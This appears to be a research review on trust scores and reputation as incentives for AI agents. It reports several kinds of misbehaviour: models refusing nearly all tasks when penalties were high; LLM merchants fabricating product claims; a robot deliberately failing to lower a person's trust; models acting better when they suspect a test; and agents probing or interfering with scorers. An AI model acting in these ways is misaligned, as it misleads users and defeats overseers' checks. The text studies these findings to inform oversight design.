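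The premium depends on the risk that the collateral doesn't cover. Suppose an agent handles $1,000 with a 15 percent chance of losing it all, and posts $500 as collateral. The underwriter's expected payout is 0.15 × $500 = $75, so the premium is $75 plus a margin for costs and profit.

Hua and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. With accurate risk estimates and no margin, insurance cut users' losses by 61 percent, but the underwriter ended 1,412 in debt. With a margin of 100 percent, fewer users bought insurance and losses fell by only 24 percent. An underwriter that recognised none of the risky jobs lost 67,483.

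Hua and colleagues take the smaller debt as evidence that an underwriter needs a margin to survive. In their formulas, however, a premium with no margin exactly covers the average loss, so the debt probably came from bad luck in that run. An underwriter still needs reserves or a margin to survive bad luck, but the simulation doesn't show how large they should be. The researchers chose the simulation's failure rates and behavioural rules themselves and did not try to match real markets.

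The simulation doesn't test whether collateral makes agents careful, because each agent has a fixed chance of failure whatever it stands to lose. Failures fell by 12 to 23 percent, depending on the margin, but only because the scheme screened out risky jobs. Some agents refused to post collateral, and some of those jobs never went ahead.

An agent's owner would probably post the collateral. The owner would then have a reason to choose and supervise the agent carefully, but the agent would have a reason to be cautious only if it cared about the owner's money or about losing future work. Insurance could even weaken supervision, since a user who expects full compensation has less reason to check what the agent is doing.

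Compensation is still useful when reputation fails, because the user gets the money back whatever the agent's motives were. But it works only for losses that people can price. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that harms such as defamation, loss of privacy or psychological damage have no agreed monetary measure. An operator can't easily work out how large a stake should be for those harms, and so has more reason to limit what even a highly trusted agent can do.

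## What have robots and language models done when they were scored?

No published experiment seems to have given a language-model agent a lasting trust score that controls its permissions and then measured whether it chose safer actions. In the closest study, *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave AI merchants in a simulated market a star rating that affected their later sales. But they counted false advertising claims, not choices between safe and risky options. The table compares this study with the less direct evidence.

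| Evidence | Does the score last? | What a good record brings | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants with star ratings | Yes | More sales | False claims |
| Robots working with people | Yes, as a person's trust | Fewer interruptions | Interruptions, trust and the team's points |
| Questions with penalties for mistakes | No | Nothing beyond the points | How often models declined to answer |
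| Repeated games | Sometimes, as other players' opinions | Cooperation from others | Cooperation, payoffs and opinions |
| Tests that a model may recognise | No | Nothing stated | Misbehaviour |

### Robots that planned around trust

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm and a person cleared a table together. The robot reached for one object at a time, and the person could let it continue or take the object instead. The team got no points if the person stepped in. The table shows the points for letting the robot try and the probability of success needed to break even.

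| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle (three of them) | +1 | 0 | 0% |
| Fish can | +2 | −4 | 67% |
| Wine glass | +3 | −9 | 75% |

The robot couldn't observe the person's trust, so it estimated it from events such as whether the person stepped in, using a model fitted to data from 222 online participants. It then planned its moves to earn the most points over the whole task. It moved the bottles first, when the person had nothing to lose by letting it try, and left the glass until last. A comparison robot that didn't account for trust started with the glass, which was worth the most.

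In an online experiment with 201 participants, people stepped in 31 percent less often on the glass and 54 percent less often on the can when the robot planned around trust. In an experiment with a real robot and 20 participants, people stepped in 71 percent less often on the glass and never on the can. The robot always succeeded in these experiments, so every intervention lost the team points.

Starting with low-risk objects was therefore a good way to earn trust, but the robot didn't have to give up any work to do it. It had to clear the whole table anyway, so it changed only the order. The experiment doesn't show whether a robot should give up valuable work to protect its reputation.

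Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that would fail with the glass 90 percent of the time. Letting it try would lose 7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9), so the person should step in. They also lowered the reward for a bottle to 0.3 points and allowed the robot to fail on purpose.

The plan that earned the most points started with the can, to find out how much the person trusted the robot. If the person let it continue, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would trust it less and take the glass. A robot that tried to maximise trust instead started with the glass. People were most likely to step in at that point, and a failure would do less damage because trust was still low. (In the data, as with the beta score described earlier, a failure cost more trust when trust was high.)

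Over 10,000 simulated runs, the robot that maximised trust averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 for the one that maximised performance. The difference is modest, and the researchers didn't test either plan on people, who might react badly to a robot that dropped things on purpose. But the reason for the difference applies beyond this experiment: if people trust a robot more than its abilities justify, they stop intervening when they should.

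### Easy successes and hard ones

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studied how a robot loses and regains trust. In simulation, the robot collected objects from grocery shelves. It could try by itself or ask a human supervisor to steer its arm, and the supervisor could interrupt an attempt that looked likely to fail. The robot succeeded 97 percent of the time on easy tasks and 75 percent of the time when there were obstacles.

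The researchers treated trust as either low or high and estimated how it changed from the behaviour of 33 participants.

| What the robot did | Chance that low trust became high | Chance that high trust became low |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded at an easy task | 0 | 0 |
| Succeeded at a hard task | 0.64 | 0 |
| Failed at an easy task | 0 | 0.71 |
| Failed at a hard task | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Asked for help with an easy task | 0 | 0 |
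| Asked for help with a hard task | 0.13 | 0 |

Success on a hard task often restored trust, but success on easy tasks did not help. Failure damaged trust more when the task was easy. A score that correctly accounted for difficulty would behave in roughly the same way, because almost any robot can do an easy task.

Many scoring rules work differently. Nomotic's rule adds 0.01 for every completed action, whether easy or hard. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a running average that moves an agent's reputation towards its average task performance. Under either rule, an agent can repair a damaged reputation with a series of easy tasks, unless the performance measure accounts for difficulty. The supervisors in this experiment would probably not have trusted the agent any more after those tasks.

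The estimates for low trust are imprecise. The 0.64 estimate has an uncertainty of 0.27. The estimate for asking for help is 0.13 with an uncertainty of 0.17, so asking for help may not restore trust at all.

Mangalindan and colleagues used the estimates to plan when the robot should ask for help. A success earned 3 points, a failure lost 4, a request for help earned 1, and an interruption earned nothing. Under the best plan, the robot never asked for help on easy tasks, and asked on hard ones unless the probability that trust was high exceeded about 0.73. In a second experiment, 18 people worked with this robot and with one that ignored trust and never asked for help. The median score was 84 points with the robot that used trust and 69 with the one that ignored it. Afterwards, people also reported more trust in the robot that used it.

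A simple calculation that ignores the future gives the same threshold as the plan, although the researchers describe the plan as building trust when trust is low. If the supervisor lets the robot try a hard task, the robot earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Asking for help earns 1 point for certain, so asking is better when the chance of an interruption is above 20 percent. Supervisors let the robot try 94 percent of the time when their trust was high and 43 percent when it was low, so the chance of an interruption is above 20 percent when the probability of high trust is below about 0.73.

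The robot did better to ask a distrustful supervisor for help because that supervisor would often have interrupted anyway, so its caution may have had little to do with protecting its reputation.

### Do language models hold back when mistakes cost more?

To protect a score sensibly, a language model has to adjust its behaviour to the penalty for a mistake. Researchers have tested whether models do this by giving them questions they can decline to answer.

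*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposed the confidence targets described earlier. (One example in the paper gives a penalty of 2 points for a target of 75 percent, but the paper's formula gives 3.) The paper calls a model "behaviorally calibrated" if, for every target, it answers exactly when its chance of being right is above that target. Researchers can check this by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates at different targets, without asking it how confident it is.

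The paper didn't test whether models do this. But nine of the ten benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so tuning a model to do well on them trains it to guess.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, gain 1 for a right answer and get 0 for "I don't know." The questions came from tests of school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. Even at the highest penalties, the models typically declined fewer than 1 percent of the questions and got more than 10 percent wrong. With a 25-point penalty, a model that answers everything and gets 10 percent wrong averages −1.6 points per question, while one that declines every question scores 0. Reasoning models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the others.

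*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found much the same, using some of the same school mathematics and graduate-level science questions and a harder set. Models kept answering almost everything as the penalties rose. Their choices were close to the best policy when the penalty for a mistake was 5 points or less, but not when it was 10 or more. We would expect this from models that ignore the penalty, because answering is more often the right choice when the penalty is small.

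By contrast, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B declined more questions when the researchers told it to use a higher confidence threshold. Its response was imperfect, since a 1-point rise in its confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. When given no threshold, it tended to answer if its confidence was above about 39 percent.

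That experiment gave the model a threshold, while the other two gave a penalty that the model had to convert into one. The conversion may be part of the difficulty. If so, an operator would get more caution by telling an agent "act only if you are 90 percent sure" than by telling it that a failure loses nine times as many points as a success gains. But the experiments also used different models and questions, and newer models may do better with both kinds of instruction.

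### Training with penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues got much larger effects by using the penalty in training instead of in the prompt. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles, each with a different penalty. With no penalty, the model almost never declined a puzzle and got about 15 percent wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5 points, it got fewer than 2 percent wrong and declined 5 to 10 percent of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95 percent of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20 points, it declined every puzzle.

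The copy with a penalty of 10 points briefly did the same, declining 97 percent of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training. By step 300, it declined only 10 percent. It seems to have learned that refusing was safe before it learned when refusing was necessary, so a designer who stopped training too early would have had a cautious but nearly useless model.

On harder mathematics problems with a larger model, raising the training penalty from 0 to 10 points cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 percent. It also cut right answers from about 89 to 63 percent, so the model lost about three right answers for each mistake it avoided. This trade is worthwhile if a mistake is ten times as bad as a right answer is good.

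This caution differs from the kind a trust score relies on. Training changes what a model tends to do, while a trust score is supposed to influence an agent that works out the consequences for itself. Such an agent should become bolder as soon as the operator reduces the penalty. To test for this, Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of penalties and stated the current one in each prompt. As the penalty rose from 0 to 10, the share of problems the model declined rose by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies.

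He and colleagues point out that training with a fixed penalty gives a model only one trade-off between accuracy and the number of questions it answers. Their method trains a single model to adjust to the confidence target in the prompt. Their results suggest that models can learn to follow a stated rule, and that the weak response in other tests comes at least partly from how developers train them.

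In all these tests, a model that loses 100 points on one question has the same options on the next. The tests therefore measure whether a model follows a scoring rule, but not whether it protects a record.

### Merchants with star ratings

Yang and colleagues' merchants did have a record to protect. They were language models that wrote product listings and competed for buyers over several rounds. Falsely calling a product "organic" or "fully waterproof" attracted buyers at first, but could lead to complaints, a lower rating and fewer sales later. The platform never learned which claims were true. When competition was strong, the models made up 63 to 80 percent of the attributes they added, even when told to be honest.

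In each round, a merchant's rating r, between 0 and 1, recovered slightly towards 1 and fell by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the rate of complaints and c sets the overall severity. The rule ignores complaints up to the rate τ, because some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Without this allowance, honest merchants lose sales. A beta score, for example, cost them 4 percent of their sales in the simulation. The factor 1 + λr makes the deduction larger for merchants with good ratings, because buyers check their claims less carefully. With the λ of 3.6 that Yang and colleagues used, the same excess of complaints costs a merchant with the top rating 4.6 times as much as one with a rating near zero.

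With this allowance, a merchant could lie just enough to keep complaints below τ. When the researchers told the models to do this, the models couldn't judge how much to lie. They made up 47 to 77 percent of the attributes they added, so their ratings collapsed.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the rating itself made merchants more honest by comparing four conditions in markets of 30 merchants over six rounds. Lying affected a merchant's rating in only two of the four conditions.

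| Does lying lower the rating? | Text added to the prompt | Effect on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Baseline |
| No | A general request to reflect | Almost none |
| Yes | The same general request | Almost none |
| Yes | A reminder, after the rating has fallen, to reconsider whatever may have hurt ratings and sales | A large fall |

The penalty alone barely changed what the models did. The penalty and the reminder together reduced the share of false claims by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The reductions for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were 17 and 34 points, not necessarily in that order. In the runs that produced these figures, the reminder stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run. When it appeared only after a merchant's rating fell, the merchants went back to lying once their ratings had recovered.

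Explaining the rule didn't stop the false claims either. In another test, the prompt for every round included the rule that false claims lead to lower ratings and fewer sales. The models often wrote about correcting themselves, but about half of their added claims were still false. With the reminder instead, the false share fell to between 6 and 31 percent.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, because they lied when lying carried no penalty and stopped when it lost them sales. But Yang and colleagues also report that showing a reminder in every round made merchants honest even when lying carried no penalty. The reminder's wording can therefore produce honesty by itself, and the falling rating may have mattered mostly because it made the reminder appear.

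A merchant that planned ahead would be careful before its rating fell, and would have a strong reason to stay careful once the rating recovered, since this rule punishes highly rated merchants most. These merchants instead reacted to a loss that had already happened. An operator of similar agents should probably not expect a trust score to work in the background, and may need to show the agent each fall in its score and prompt it to think about the cause.

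All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and six rounds give a merchant little time to benefit from a good rating. More capable models might plan further ahead, which could make them more honest or better at using the loophole.

### Reputation in repeated games

Other researchers have let agents judge each other instead of giving them a score. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses a donation game in which one agent can give up some of its own payoff to help another. No two agents meet more than once, so the recipient can never return the favour. A self-interested agent has a reason to help only if others will hear about it. The agents spread the news through public gossip. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), this gossip can sustain cooperation if each agent reads the others' messages before deciding whether to help.

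This is encouraging for trust scores, because the agents seem to have given up an immediate gain when only reputation could make up for it. However, the donor knows how much it will lose by helping, so the game is a better test of generosity than of caution. The game's length also matters. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* criticises an earlier study for using a game with a fixed end, where self-interested agents have no reason to cooperate in the last round or, by the same logic, in any earlier one.

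Language models can also form lasting opinions of one another. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), five agents played 50 games of Avalon, in which some players secretly work against the group. The agents remembered earlier games and wrote reflections after each one. In these reflections, they called one player "subtle" 38 times and another "straightforward" 29 times, though they described several players as both. The counts show that reputations formed, but not whether any player took fewer risks to protect its reputation.

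Behaviour in such games varies a lot between models. *When Agents Lie* (2026) had groups of identical agents play six games and recorded how much they trusted each other. In a weakest-link game, contributing a lot is risky because the outcome usually depends on the member who contributes least. Groups of Claude Opus 4.6 always earned 5 points per agent in this game, while groups of GPT-5.2 averaged 0.62 and sometimes lost 6. The averages were much closer in a public goods game, where members contribute to a shared pot, ranging from 5.15 to 5.59 across the three models tested. We can't tell from payoffs alone whether an agent cooperated to keep the others' trust or for some other reason.

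### Risky choices

Most experiments on language models' attitudes to risk give the models no reputation to protect, including Mikaelson and colleagues' lotteries, Rong and colleagues' poker games, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues' coin flips. Sakib and colleagues' meme game, with its threat of elimination, is closer to a trust score. But karma in the game rewarded popularity, so the models had to earn more of it as well as avoid losing it.

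*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) uses a task that could be the basis for a more direct test. Over 120 rounds, a model chooses among nine locations for rewards of up to 81 points, and loses 10 if a predator attacks. The instructions give the rewards and the loss, but the model has to learn from experience how often each of two predators attacks. Agents at work usually aren't told the exact chance that an action will fail either.

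Researchers could add a score that falls after each attack, with higher scores giving access to better locations in later sessions. They would need to compare this with a version where the score doesn't affect access, because a model might become more careful just from seeing a number fall. They could also vary how many sessions remain. A model protecting the score for its future value should take more risks near the end, while a model cautious by habit should not.

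### Models that suspect a test

A trust score works only if an agent thinks its behaviour counts, so it matters whether models behave differently when they believe someone is testing them. If a model misbehaves less often in runs where it remarks that the situation looks like a test, suspicion may not be the reason. The most artificial scenarios may be both the easiest to recognise as tests and the least tempting. A causal experiment has to change the model's belief about being tested while keeping the scenario the same.

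In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers edited the reasoning to add this awareness and more common when they removed it. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests. Editing a model's reasoning is artificial, but it provides much stronger evidence than a correlation.

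Trust scores are partly meant to make agents behave better when observed, but they can be misleading if an agent can tell which tasks the operator will check. Suppose an agent cuts corners in 1 percent of the tasks it expects the operator to check and 10 percent of the others. If the operator scores only the first group, the agent will appear 99 percent reliable, although it is only 90 percent reliable on the other tasks.

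Checks that look like ordinary work would help. Suppose a shortcut earns an agent 2 points but loses it 20 if the operator checks that task. If the operator checks a fifth of all tasks and the agent can't tell which, the average penalty is 4 points, twice the gain, so the agent shouldn't take the shortcut. If the agent can tell which tasks are checked, it will take the shortcut in the other four-fifths. Some agents have also tried to find out how a scorer works, or to interfere with it, instead of doing the task. An operator therefore has to hide the timing of the checks and prevent the agent from inspecting or altering the scoring system.
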